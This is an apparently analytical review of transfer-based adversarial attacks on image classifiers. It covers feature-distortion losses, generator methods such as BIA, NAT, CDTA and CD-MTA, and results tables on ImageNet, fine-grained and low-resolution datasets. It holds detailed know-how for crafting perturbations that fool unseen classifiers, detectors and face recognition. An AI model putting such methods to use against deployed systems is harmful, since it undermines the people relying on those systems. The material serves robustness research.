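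CheXNet may also have more in common with the photograph classifiers than it appears to, because Rajpurkar and colleagues started its training from the weights of an ImageNet model. If Naseer and colleagues' copy also started from ImageNet weights, the surrogate and the targets shared some training data. The results don't show an obvious benefit from this, since DenseNet-121, which has the same architecture as CheXNet, was the hardest of the three targets to fool.

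Nakka and Salzmann also repeated this experiment and got higher numbers. On DenseNet-121, the one target the two papers share, Naseer and colleagues' relativistic attack with paintings reached 55.3% instead of 29.0%, and GAP reached 73.7%. GAP averaged 59.0% over all targets and training sets, and the relativistic attack averaged 50.0%. Nakka and Salzmann didn't measure noise, but the DenseNet-121 rates are too far above the 17% in the table for noise to explain.

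The transfer from an X-ray model seems real, and possibly stronger than first reported, but it doesn't depend on the relativistic loss. CheXNet scores each disease separately, so its training doesn't push one score far above the rest, as an ImageNet classifier's training does. The ordinary loss may therefore already have enough gradient. That would explain why the relativistic loss didn't help, but not why it made the results worse.

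### Two halves of ImageNet

A test in the supplement avoids the problem of shared pretraining. Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet into two non-overlapping sets of 500 classes and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each. They measured transfer to unseen classes with these networks, using the 25,000 validation images of each half. The relativistic loss lowered the target's accuracy more than ordinary cross-entropy did.

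The networks were trained from scratch, so pretrained weights can't explain any transfer between the halves. But both halves are ImageNet photographs from the same sources with similar pixel statistics, so the test changes the set of labels but not the kind of image. It also used per-image gradient attacks instead of the generator, and it compared two losses with each other without comparing either to noise.

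Naseer and colleagues conclude that different architectures and even different domains share a space of adversarial solutions. Their experiments support the narrower claim that an attacker with an ImageNet classifier can do without ImageNet photographs, and that a perturbation made using an X-ray model can fool ImageNet classifiers more often than noise does, by a margin that varies widely with the training images and the target classifier. Testing the broad claim cleanly would require a surrogate trained from scratch on another kind of image.

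Later work has mostly followed the easier experiment. The generators released with *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"* cover four ImageNet surrogates but not CheXNet, and Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark describes the attack as training on paintings or cartoons and transferring to ImageNet. The original paper tested the attack only on ImageNet classifiers. *NAT* reports that the attack lowered the average accuracy of bird, car and aircraft classifiers only from 90.8% to 70.7%. GAP lowered it about as much, to 69.8%.

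## How do attacks on middle-layer features work without labels?

These attacks replace the classification loss with one computed from the activations of an intermediate layer in the surrogate. The attacker changes the pixels so that those activations move far from their clean values or lose their variation. Neither goal refers to a class, so the images don't need labels and the surrogate's classes don't have to match the target's. Most of the alternatives to cross-entropy that Wang and colleagues review work on features this way. The surrogate has nearly always been trained with labels, though, which probably affects which layers are worth attacking.

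### What a label-based loss leaves out

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the surrogate's score for class i is p′ᵢ − [i = y], as derived for the relativistic loss. Carried back to the last layer of features h, where each score is a′ᵢ = wᵢ·h plus a constant, it becomes

∂CE/∂h = Σᵢ (p′ᵢ − [i = y]) wᵢ.

The coefficients add up to zero, so the loss depends on the features only through differences between the surrogate's class vectors wᵢ. A chest X-ray model with 14 outputs has at most 13 independent differences, while its DenseNet-121 backbone ends in 1,024 features. A feature change orthogonal to all of these differences doesn't affect the loss, even if a bird classifier or a detector would depend on it.

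A feature loss such as ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖², where F is the output of the chosen layer, measures changes in every direction. The calculation doesn't use the layers after F, so the attacker could delete them.

### Pushing features away from their clean values

An early version, published in 2018 by Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, still kept the label. It maximises

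CE(x′, y) + λ Σ_d ‖T(F_d(x)) − T(F_d(x′))‖ + η Σᵢ |Rᵢ(x′ − x)|,

where F_d is the output of layer d and y is the surrogate's own prediction. T takes the square root of each activation's size and keeps its sign, so that a few large activations don't dominate. R averages the perturbation over 3-by-3 neighbourhoods. The last term therefore rewards smooth patterns, which later convolutions are less likely to average away.

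Zhou and colleagues added the feature term because the gradient of the label loss can become tiny as it passes back through a deep network. Their results on ImageNet classifiers fit that explanation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, Inception-v4 classified 22.1% of images correctly under their method, compared with 67.7% under repeated gradient steps on the label loss alone and 94.6% under random noise. With VGG-16, a shallower surrogate whose gradients were far larger, their method did slightly worse than the label loss (28.1% accuracy against 24.5%).

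*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses no labels. The attack maximises only the distance between F(x′) and F(x) at one layer, within the budget. It first adds random noise to the image, then takes the usual clipped gradient-sign steps.

The noise is necessary because the distance starts at its minimum, zero, where the gradient gives no direction. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the label loss sets the first step instead. If M is the matrix of the features' sensitivities to the pixels, small noise δ changes the features by about Mδ, and the gradient of the squared distance is about 2MᵀMδ. Multiplying repeatedly by MᵀM favours the pixel patterns that the layer amplifies most. The sign step and the clipping alter the details, but the attack is essentially a search for these patterns and doesn't involve a class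 boundary.

Naseer and colleagues got the idea of maximising feature distortion directly from comparing two label-based attacks. When they ran plain gradient steps on Inception-v3 for longer, the feature distortion shrank, and so did the fooling rate on Inception-v4. Adding momentum kept the distortion from shrinking. The comparison shows only a correlation between distortion and fooling rate. As a defence, they used the perturbed images to train a network that cleans images before any classifier, detector or segmentation model receives them, so the attack used for training couldn't be tied to one task.

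Methods differ in how many layers they use. Zhou and colleagues usually sum the distances over all layers. Naseer and colleagues found that extra layers barely raised the success rate and made the attack much slower. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) starts from a finished adversarial image and fine-tunes it at one chosen layer.

Increasing the distance from an image's clean features doesn't specify where the features should move, so these attacks are untargeted. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) describes one targeted variant that pulls an image's features towards those of another class, which makes the objective depend on a class again.

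### Flattening the feature map

Lu and colleagues need no clean reference at all. Their method, dispersion reduction, lowers the standard deviation of a feature map, by analogy with lowering a photograph's contrast until its objects are hard to make out. It works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, x′ = x.
2. Pass x′ through the surrogate up to layer k and read off the feature map.
3. Compute the standard deviation of all the values in the map.
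4. Compute its gradient with respect to the pixels.
5. Move the pixels a step against that gradient.
6. Clip every pixel to within ε of its original value, and return to step 2.

Most of the experiments used 100 steps, with a step size of 4 and a perturbation budget of 16. The attack doesn't need to start from a noisy image, because the values in an ordinary image's feature map already have some spread to reduce.

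To see what a step does, write the feature map as n numbers aᵢ with mean ā and standard deviation s, so that s² = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1). Differentiating both sides with respect to one value aⱼ gives 2s · ∂s/∂aⱼ = 2(aⱼ − ā)/(n − 1). The mean also depends on aⱼ, but that contribution cancels because the deviations add up to zero. Hence

∂s/∂aⱼ = (aⱼ − ā) / ((n − 1)s).

A step against this gradient moves each value towards the mean by an amount proportional to its distance from the mean. The formula agrees with the one in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work. The later paper has 2/√(n − 1) where it should have 1/(n − 1), which makes the gradient too large by a factor of 2√(n − 1), or about 1,800 for the VGG-16 layer under attack, which has 802,816 values. The sign is still correct,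 and a smaller step size can compensate for the extra factor.

Now suppose that a class score is a weighted sum of these features, y_c = w_c·a. After a step of size α, it changes by

Δy_c = −α Cov(w_c, a) / s,

where Cov is the covariance between the weights and the features. Lu and colleagues argue that the weights of the correct class must be aligned with the features, since that class has the highest score. The covariance is then positive and the score falls. They add that y_c could be any useful activation, in a network for any task.

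### Does the argument explain the errors?

A high score doesn't guarantee a positive covariance. For example, features (4, 1, 1), whose mean is 2, and weights (1, 2, 2) give a score of 8 but a covariance of −1. Shrinking the features halfway to their mean, to (3, 1.5, 1.5), raises the score to 9.

Even when the correct score does fall, the answer may not change. With weights (1, 0, 0) for the correct class and (0, 1, 0) for a rival, the same shrinkage lowers the correct score from 4 to 3 and raises the rival's from 1 to 1.5. The correct class still wins, though its softmax probability drops from 95% to 82%. In general, shrinking the features by a fraction q of the way to their mean turns each score into

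y′ᵢ = (1 − q)yᵢ + qā · (sum of the weights of class i).

If every class has the same weight sum and no bias, the second term is the same for every class, so the ranking can't change until q reaches 1, where all classes tie. By this argument, the attack would lower such a network's confidence without causing errors.

The errors must come from what this simple model leaves out. If the rival class has a bias of 2, the scores go from 4 against 3 to 3 against 3.5, and the prediction changes. A later unit that computes max(0, a₁ − 3) goes from 1 to 0. A detector that reports an object only when the score exceeds 3.5 stops reporting it, which matches the pictures in Lu and colleagues' appendix, where objects vanish from the output. By contrast, layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, would undo uniform shrinkage exactly, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the spread.

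The shrinkage is also idealised, because the attacker can change the features only by changing pixels. A small pixel step of size τ against the gradient changes the features by −τMMᵀ∇s, where M is again the matrix of sensitivities and ∇s the gradient derived above. This reduces the spread but doesn't move every value straight towards the mean, so some of the damage may come from distortion that has little to do with flatness. Later attacks that *increase* the spread lowered accuracy about as much, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the image simply becomes featureless.

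### Which layer works best

Lu and colleagues attacked different layers of VGG-16 and tested the images on two detectors and two segmentation networks. Attacking the middle layers did the most damage and also reduced the standard deviation of the features the most. They explain the smaller drops elsewhere by noting that the pixel budget limits the reduction in early layers, while the standard deviation in late layers is already small. They suggest choosing the layer by the size of this drop, which does not require access to the target model.

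The earlier version gives figures for three layers each of two surrogates, tested on 1,000 ImageNet images. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate and layer | Inception-v3 accuracy | DenseNet accuracy | RetinaNet mAP | YOLOv3 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, early (conv1.2) | 52.5% | 29.3% | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| VGG-16, middle (conv3.3) | 28.7% | 34.6% | 18.3 | 33.8 |
| VGG-16, late (conv5.1) | 35.5% | 44.8% | 34.0 | 41.5 |
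| ResNet-152, early (conv1) | 53.7% | 63.1% | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152, middle (conv3.8.3) | 25.8% | 34.7% | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152, late (conv5.3.3) | 28.4% | 41.5% | 20.5 | 38.5 |

Attacking the middle layer works best in five of the eight comparisons. VGG-16's early layer is stronger against DenseNet, and ResNet-152's late layer is stronger against both detectors. Favoring middle layers is therefore a fair rule for VGG-16, but less reliable for ResNet-152.

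Naseer and colleagues also found conv3.3 to be the best VGG layer for their distance objective. They argue that early layers respond to low-level features and late ones are too specific to the label space. Their explanation concerns which features other networks share, whereas Lu and colleagues' concerns how far the attack can move those features. The layer tests can't separate the two explanations, since changing the layer changes both factors. Nakka and Salzmann draw on both, reporting that attacking the first layers takes a larger perturbation budget and that attacks on the last layers work on the surrogate but transfer poorly.

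### Training a generator on features

Nakka and Salzmann keep the training loop of the earlier generators but have the frozen surrogate return a feature map instead of class scores. The generator learns to maximise

L = ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖²,

the sum of squared differences over all positions and channels of one layer. (A channel is the output of one filter, and usually responds to one kind of pattern.) They tried about five blocks in each surrogate and settled on conv4-1 for VGG-16, slightly deeper than the layer in the per-image attacks. The best layer didn't depend on the target. They can't guarantee that it is optimal, however, and a combination of layers might do better.

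Switching to the feature loss helps most where label-based losses were weakest. With ImageNet surrogates and a budget of 10, the average fooling rate on other ImageNet classifiers is 86.8% when the generator trains on ImageNet photographs, about 10 points above the relativistic loss. When the generator trains on chest X-rays, the rate is 56.7%, about 20 points above the relativistic loss. With the chest X-ray surrogate, the average fooling rate is 68.5%, which is 9.5 points above GAP and 18.5 above the relativistic loss. This fits the point about 13 directions, since the feature loss isn't restricted to differences between diseases.

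The trained generators produce repeating textures that resemble the patterns that most strongly activate the filters they disturb. Nakka and Salzmann noticed that only a few filters respond strongly. *NAT* found that in VGG-16, about 424 of the layer's 512 channels (83%) hardly changed, and the eight that changed most all responded to similar circular textures. The squared distance probably contributes to this, because it favors large changes in a few channels over small changes in many. Moving one channel by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while moving ten channels by 1 each adds only 10.

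### Single channels and self-supervised transformers

*NAT* exploits this concentration by training a separate generator for each channel. Each generator's loss is the same squared distance, restricted to its channel, so different generators learn different textures. Training all 512 generators in full would take a lot of compute, so *NAT* first trains each one for about 15 minutes on 3% of ImageNet, ranks them by how well they fool a held-out DenseNet-121, and fully trains the best 40. The attacker can then use the top-ranked generator alone or, if they can query the target, try several in turn. Some of the 40 may still attack similar patterns, and the method covers only one layer of one surrogate.

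In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) also remove labels from the surrogate's training. Their attack, dSVA, trains one generator against two vision transformers, DINO and MAE, that learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs. DINO learned to give matching features to different views of the same picture, which favours overall shape. MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of a picture, which favours texture.

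A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes a query, a key and a value vector for each. It compares queries with keys to determine how much each patch draws on the values of the others. Wu and colleagues attack the keys in DINO and the queries in MAE, because these transferred better than the layer's full output. The generator learns to lower the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed vectors, with more weight on patches that receive more of the network's attention. The losses from the two networks are weighted equally.

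In Wu and colleagues' two self-supervised networks, transfer tends to improve with depth up to the second-to-last layer and drops only at the last, so the best layer is later than in VGG. This supports Naseer and colleagues' explanation that VGG's late layers transfer badly because they have specialised in the training labels. If so, a network trained without labels should have features that transfer well until much later. However, Wu and colleagues compared layers only in the self-supervised networks, so the transformer architecture could also explain the pattern. They tested the training method separately with the architecture held fixed, and both self-supervised surrogates gave better transfer than one trained on labels.

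## How well do ImageNet-trained attacks fool classifiers of other datasets?

ImageNet-trained attacks greatly reduce the accuracy of classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, but have little effect on a classifier of house numbers. The standard test comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained generators on ImageNet alone and tested them on seven other datasets at a perturbation budget of 10. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, their Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA) lowered average accuracy from 90.85% to 40.65% on three fine-grained datasets, each made up of varieties of one kind of thing. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, accuracy fell only from 96.03% to 88.03%. Forcing a classifier to give a particular wrong answer is much harder. Even at a budget of 16, an attack designed for this by Gonçalves and colleagues succeeds at most 21% of the time.

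### The cosine loss

BIA keeps the generator and clipping step of Naseer and colleagues but replaces their relativistic loss, which needs class scores, with a feature loss. The generator learns to lower the cosine similarity

L = F(x)·F(x′) / (‖F(x)‖ ‖F(x′)‖),

where F is the output of a middle layer of the frozen surrogate. The squared distance that Nakka and Salzmann used also rewards a generator for making active features stronger, but the cosine only responds to a change in their proportions. Suppose the clean features are (3, 4, 0). Doubling them to (6, 8, 0) gives a squared distance of 25, but the cosine stays at its worst value, 1. Replacing them with (0, 0, 5) brings the cosine to 0. In VGG-16 the attacked layer has no negative values, so 0 is the lowest possible cosine, and the generator reaches it only if no feature is active in both images.

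Zhang and colleagues trained each generator for a single pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million images. When they compared layers of a ResNet-152 surrogate, an early layer worked best against low-resolution datasets such as CIFAR-10, a middle layer against the fine-grained datasets, and a late layer against other ImageNet classifiers. This fits the view that late features are specific to the surrogate's domain.

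### Two additions to the loss

**Random normalisation** addresses the difference in brightness and contrast between datasets. During training, each clean image and its perturbed version pass through

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′)/σ′ + μ

before they reach the surrogate. Here μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation for pixels on a 0 to 1 scale, and μ′ and σ′ are random draws with averages of 0.50 and 0.75. The surrogate normally subtracts μ and divides by σ, so it ends up seeing (x − μ′)/σ′. ImageNet's σ is about 0.23, so an average σ′ of 0.75 cuts the contrast to roughly 30% of normal. The generator has to disrupt features in washed-out images whose brightness and contrast keep changing.

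The variation may matter more than the low contrast. With VGG-16, random normalisation lowered accuracy on the fine-grained datasets by a further 7.9 percentage points, of which only 3.16 came from raising the average σ′ from 0.25, which is close to ordinary contrast, to 0.75. Ordinary data augmentation (cropping, flipping and colour jitter) weakened the attack. Zhang and colleagues chose the averages by comparing accuracy on the target datasets. An attacker without access to those datasets couldn't do this, so the published scores slightly overstate the attack's strength.

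**Domain-agnostic attention** weights the positions in the feature map. At each position p, the weight is the average response over all C channels,

A(p) = |Σ_c F_c(p)| / C,

computed on the clean image. Both feature maps are multiplied by A before the cosine is taken, so a position with twice the average response counts four times as much in the product F(x)·F(x′). The idea is that individual channels sometimes respond to the background, while their average tends to pick out the object. For one photograph of a car, the average from the ImageNet surrogate looked much like the average from a network trained on cars.

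### Seven datasets

The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. CIFAR-100 is a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, and STL-10 contains 96-by-96-pixel photographs of ten classes. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are averages over three target networks.

| Dataset | Clean | Relativistic loss | BIA | BIA + random normalisation | BIA + attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
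| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3 | 32.4 | 22.5 | 20.8 | 21.7 |
| STL-10 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| SVHN | 96.0 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| CUB birds | 86.9 | 67.7 | 47.9 | 42.5 | 39.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.6 | 77.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 47.7 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 92.1 | 64.4 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 34.7 |

The headline figures come from two versions of the attack. Random normalisation gave 52.81% on CIFAR-10 and 88.03% on SVHN, while attention gave the fine-grained average of 40.65%. An attacker who knows nothing about the target has to choose a version in advance, and random normalisation is probably safer. It was best on all four low-resolution datasets and still reduced the fine-grained average to 43.17%.

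Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the split. The low-resolution classifiers normalise their input with different constants from ImageNet's, a difference that random normalisation helps to offset. Their coarser images may also produce features that the attention map doesn't fit.

None of these comparisons includes random noise, so it isn't clear how much of the eight-point drop on SVHN is due to the attack. PGD, run on the same surrogate with the same budget, left accuracy at 94.66%, which suggests that the other attack did cause most of the eight-point drop. The drop is still small, although it triples the error rate from 4% to 12%.

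### The surrogate matters more than the additions

Replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 while keeping the attention weights lowers average accuracy on the fine-grained datasets from 40.65% to 20.75%, a larger drop than either addition produces with VGG-16. The same generator reduces the accuracy of ResNet-50 targets to 4.6% on cars and 3.9% on aircraft.

The order is reversed on CIFAR-10, where plain BIA leaves 57.4% accuracy with VGG-16 and 72.0% with DenseNet-169. Wu and colleagues point out that the CIFAR classifiers in this test have a VGG-like architecture, so the difference probably comes more from the architecture than from the images.

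Zhang and colleagues also trained generators against four surrogates at once and report a large improvement over VGG-16 alone. But one of the four, DenseNet-169, does about as well by itself. With attention weights, the accuracy of the SENet154 targets (a large convolutional design) averages 27.6% under the four-surrogate attack and 27.9% under the DenseNet-169 attack. At least on fine-grained targets, the improvement may come entirely from including one good surrogate.

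The fine-grained targets may also be related to the surrogates. Unlike the low-resolution targets, they use ImageNet's normalisation constants, which suggests that they started from ImageNet weights. If so, the large drops on birds, cars and aircraft partly reflect what fine-tuning left unchanged, and the small drops on STL-10 and SVHN are closer to what an unrelated target would show. The CIFAR-100 target doesn't fit this pattern, possibly because its architecture is VGG-like.

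In the reverse direction, a generator trained only on CUB, against a bird classifier, lowered average ImageNet accuracy from about 74% to 37% when it used the attention weights. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 83% under its attack, compared with 55% under the ImageNet-trained generator's. This gap could be due to CUB's narrower subject matter or its smaller training set, which had fewer than 6,000 images.

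### Targets that never saw ImageNet

In *CDTA*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested more cleanly whether shared weights are necessary. They trained 16 target classifiers from scratch on comic books, flowers, 400 species of birds, and food. Their attack uses contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give matching features to two altered copies of the same picture.

They trained the surrogate network with SimSiam, an existing contrastive method, but removed the alterations that change colour strongly, such as conversion to greyscale, and added a filter that discards fine detail from the input. They removed the filter after training. The attack perturbs each image separately, in 30 steps with a budget of 16. It increases the distance between clean and perturbed features at several layers, each divided by the size of the clean features, and lowers the cosine similarity between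 the clean and perturbed final outputs. Before each step it randomly crops, pads and resizes the image, and it blurs the update to make the perturbation smooth.

The table gives success rates (%) averaged over four targets per dataset. The last three rows use the new attack with differently trained ResNet-50 surrogates.

| Attack | Comics | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA + attention | 67.6 | 19.0 | 41.3 | 83.5 |
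| Relativistic generator, blurred | 74.4 | 21.3 | 57.4 | 88.5 |
| Surrogate trained with labels | 66.6 | 11.3 | 64.8 | 79.5 |
| Surrogate trained with plain SimSiam | 26.1 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 40.9 |
| CDTA (modified SimSiam) | 83.8 | 27.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 |

The paper reports neither clean accuracy nor a noise baseline and appears to count any wrong answer as a success, so some successes may be mistakes the target would have made anyway. SimSiam, a poor surrogate, reached only 17.8% on birds with the same budget. Ordinary errors can hardly explain much more than that, so CDTA's 81.6% is mostly a real effect. Transfer from ImageNet to another dataset therefore doesn't depend on shared weights, though it does vary by dataset, as the flowers results show.

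Training without labels isn't enough to make a good surrogate. Unlike the self-supervised transformers of Wu and colleagues, plain SimSiam was far worse than ordinary supervised training. Li and colleagues think SimSiam's strong image alterations upset the network's balance between shape and texture. That is plausible, but they made both changes to the training together and didn't measure the balance, so their results can't separate the explanations.

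Zhang and colleagues found BIA clearly stronger than the relativistic loss with VGG-16, but here the relativistic generator beats the attention version of BIA on all four datasets. The two studies differ in budget, blurring, how the targets were trained and which target datasets they used. CDTA has no scores on CUB, Stanford Cars or FGVC Aircraft, which would allow comparison with the rest of this line of work.

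### Progress on birds, cars and aircraft

Later methods mostly still train the generator to separate middle-layer features, but they add another training signal. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) and *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) take that signal from the image-and-text model CLIP. The second paper's method, PDCL-Attack, turns the training images' class labels into text prompts and uses the prompts' embeddings to guide the generator. *FACL-Attack* (2024), also by Yang, Jeong and Yoon, instead takes account of frequency, or how coarse or fine an image's patterns are, when separating features.

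Using CLIP makes it less clear what counts as a strict test, because the attacker's tools are no longer limited to ImageNet. CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned web pictures, which very likely includes birds, cars and aircraft. Wu and colleagues exclude PDCL-Attack from their comparisons because it uses such outside knowledge.

*NAT*, which trains a separate generator for each channel of a layer, used the same nine target networks as Zhang and colleagues. The next table combines the two papers' results for attacks that use VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. Each cell is an average over the three fine-grained datasets, and lower values mean stronger attacks.

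| Attack | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | SE-ResNet101 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| Relativistic loss | 71.9 | 64.1 | 76.0 | 70.7 |
| GAP | 70.4 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| BIA | 33.8 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 51.1 |
| Nakka and Salzmann's feature loss | 24.1 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| FACL-Attack | 23.7 | 53.9 | 54.6 | 44.1 |
| BIA + random normalisation | 21.1 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 43.2 |
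| NAT, one try | 30.2 | 40.7 | 51.9 | 40.9 |
| BIA + attention | 20.9 | 49.2 | 51.9 | 40.7 |
| NAT, 40 tries | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.7 | 12.4 |

The biggest improvement came from replacing label-based losses with feature losses, which lowered the average by about 20 points. Since then, attacks limited to a single try have improved little. *NAT* reports a gain of 10 points over plain BIA, but the attention version of BIA from 2022 was already level with it. Their 0.3-point difference is too small to be meaningful, since repeated training runs of BIA varied by more than that. *NAT* does improve results against SENet154, which is less like the ImageNet networks usually used as surrogates.

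Wu and colleagues report success rates instead of accuracy for their transformer-based attack, dSVA. In their tests, its best version changed an average of 70.2% of predictions on the nine fine-grained targets, compared with 68.0% for BIA with DenseNet-169. But the attention version of BIA with that surrogate lowered the targets' accuracy by 70.1 points, so it must have changed at least 70.1% of predictions. On average, dSVA is therefore about as strong as the best attack from 2022.

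The averages don't show that BIA and dSVA are stronger against different architectures. Against ResNet-50, BIA succeeded 90.4% of the time and dSVA 64.4%. Against the two other architectures, dSVA succeeded 73.1% of the time and BIA only 56.8%. An attacker who can't find out the target's architecture might reasonably prefer dSVA. BIA with a VGG-19 surrogate beats the best dSVA version on CIFAR-10 (39.0% to 26.9%) and CIFAR-100 (68.3% to 55.5%). On SVHN and STL-10, dSVA leads by at most two points, but those leads come from picking the best of 12 versions for each dataset.

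### Why 40 tries answer a different question

*NAT*'s 12.38% counts an image as correctly classified only if the target gets all 40 perturbed versions right. One success in 40 is enough for the attack. With ten tries, the figure is 17.97%. (Another table in the paper gives 13.6% for 40 tries in what seems to be the same setting.)

The one-try score of 40.94% is the chance that a single submitted picture works. The 40-try score is the share of pictures for which at least one generator in the set works. To exploit this, an attacker has to query the target, which Zhang and colleagues forbid. The 40-try score may still be more relevant to someone defending a system, because a patient attacker can keep trying.

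Repeated tries also make weak attacks look strong. If an attack fools the target with probability p each time, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works 5% of the time would succeed on 87% of images within 40 tries if the tries were independent. Random noise, redrawn for each try, would also benefit from repetition, but less, because it tends to flip the same borderline images each time. *NAT* reports no noise baseline for 40 tries, and it tests the earlier attacks with only one try each. A fairer comparison would be with a collection of BIA generators trained with different surrogates, layers and random seeds.

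The same formula can test how different the 40 generators are. If ten independent generators each left accuracy at 41%, only about 0.01% of images would still be classified correctly under every one of the ten. The actual figure is 18%, so the generators fool many of the same images, and some images resist nearly every pattern. Ten generators together still fool many more images than one does, which supports *NAT*'s argument that attacking different channels produces different perturbations.

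### The leak in targeted attacks

A targeted attacker with only an ImageNet surrogate has no score to raise for a particular species of warbler or model of Boeing.

Earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks got around this through data leakage. Even when they trained the generator on other images, such as paintings, they computed the loss with a classifier trained on the supposedly unknown dataset. Gonçalves and colleagues report that CGNC, which describes the chosen class with a CLIP text embedding, and another method also used all of that dataset's images to learn what its classes look like. The published success rates may hold for an attacker who has the target's training data, but they aren't evidence of how well the attacks work without it.

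Without the leak, the methods tend to push images toward their training classes. Gonçalves and colleagues trained generators on 200 ImageNet classes and then targeted only the other 800. For both CGNC and GAKer, which is conditioned on images, about 30% of the misclassified images fell into one of the 200 training classes, compared with about 20% for random noise.

### A picture instead of a class

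Gonçalves and colleagues' own method, CD-MTA, replaces the class with an example picture. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the image to be attacked and the example picture into feature maps.
2. The example's features set a scale and an offset at every position, and these modify the attacked image's features. This preserves the layout of the example.
3. A decoder turns the result into a perturbation, which is added to the image, smoothed and clipped to the budget.
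4. The frozen ImageNet surrogate processes the perturbed image and the example picture. The main loss is 1 − cos(F(x′), F(x_t)), where x_t is the example and F is a middle layer.
5. A smaller loss asks the generator's own encoder to find the example's features in the perturbed image.

The main loss is nearly the reverse of BIA's, because it pulls the features towards those of another picture, while BIA pushes them away from their clean values. When Gonçalves and colleagues removed it, the success rate fell to almost zero. The smaller loss usually adds one or two percentage points to the success rate, though in one test on cars it raised the rate from 6% to 16%.

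Gonçalves and colleagues defend the need for an example picture by citing face recognition, where an attacker knows whom they want to impersonate and can presumably find a photograph of that person.

The table gives the range of success rates (%) across three surrogate models and, for the fine-grained datasets, three target models. The perturbation budget is 16.

| Dataset | Chance | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
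|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5–1.6 | 5.9–12.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2–0.5 | 4.8–18.7 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 1.0 | 1.7–1.8 | 0.6–1.2 | 5.3–21.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.8–0.9 | 2.9–4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 8.5–9.9 | 3.6–5.0 | 9.0–13.1 |
| STL-10 | 10.0 | 9.8–10.4 | 3.9–4.8 | 5.8–6.7 |
| SVHN | 10.0 | 9.8–9.9 | 2.0–2.8 | 15.7–19.3 |

On the fine-grained datasets, CD-MTA succeeds far more often than chance, while the older methods stay close to chance. It makes a CUB classifier predict the target species up to 26 times as often as random guessing would. The attack still fails about four times out of five, even in its best case.

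### Below chance on STL-10

CD-MTA's scores on CIFAR-10 fall on both sides of the 10% chance level, and its scores on STL-10 are all below it. But chance is probably not a fair baseline here. Gonçalves and colleagues pair each image with an example from a different class, so an image that keeps its correct label always counts as a failure.

A better baseline is an attack that causes errors but has no control over which ones. If the target still labels a share a of the images correctly, and its errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, the requested class comes up at a rate of

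(1 − a) / (K − 1).

With ten classes, uncontrolled errors spread evenly over the wrong classes would produce the attacker's chosen class for at most 1/9 of images, or 11.1%. On CIFAR-10, CD-MTA exceeds that limit with VGG-19 (13.1%) and ResNet-50 (11.8%) as surrogates. With DenseNet-121 it reaches 9.0%, which uncontrolled errors could produce only if the classifier got about 81% of the images wrong. On STL-10, its best score is 6.7%, which uncontrolled errors could produce only at an error rate of 60%. That seems unlikely, because BIA left STL-10 accuracy at about 68%, although BIA used a smaller budget. CD-MTA therefore probably has some control over the predicted class on STL-10, but not much.

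CGNC's scores need the opposite correction. They are so close to 10% on all three ten-class datasets that its tests may have included each image's own class among the target classes. If so, even an attack that changed nothing would score 10%, and CGNC's apparent lead over CD-MTA on STL-10 would not be evidence that it is the better attack.

Untargeted attacks were least effective on SVHN, but CD-MTA's scores on SVHN are its best among the three ten-class datasets, and all of them are above the 11.1% limit. This is possibly because house-number images share a simple layout, with the digit in the middle. An attack that copies the layout of an example picture may imitate a digit more easily than an object such as a ship.

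A targeted attack succeeds much less often when the target network was trained on a different dataset, even if the architectures stay the same. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate and a ResNet-50 target, CD-MTA succeeded 44.1% of the time on the 800 ImageNet classes that its generator hadn't trained on. When the ResNet-50 target was trained on another dataset, the success rate was 12.8% on birds, 12.4% on cars and 16.3% on aircraft. The surrogate, unlike the generator, had trained on those 800 ImageNet classes, so part of the drop may occur because it wasn't trained to recognize the new classes, rather than because the images are different.

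## Do classifier-made perturbations break object detectors and segmentation networks?

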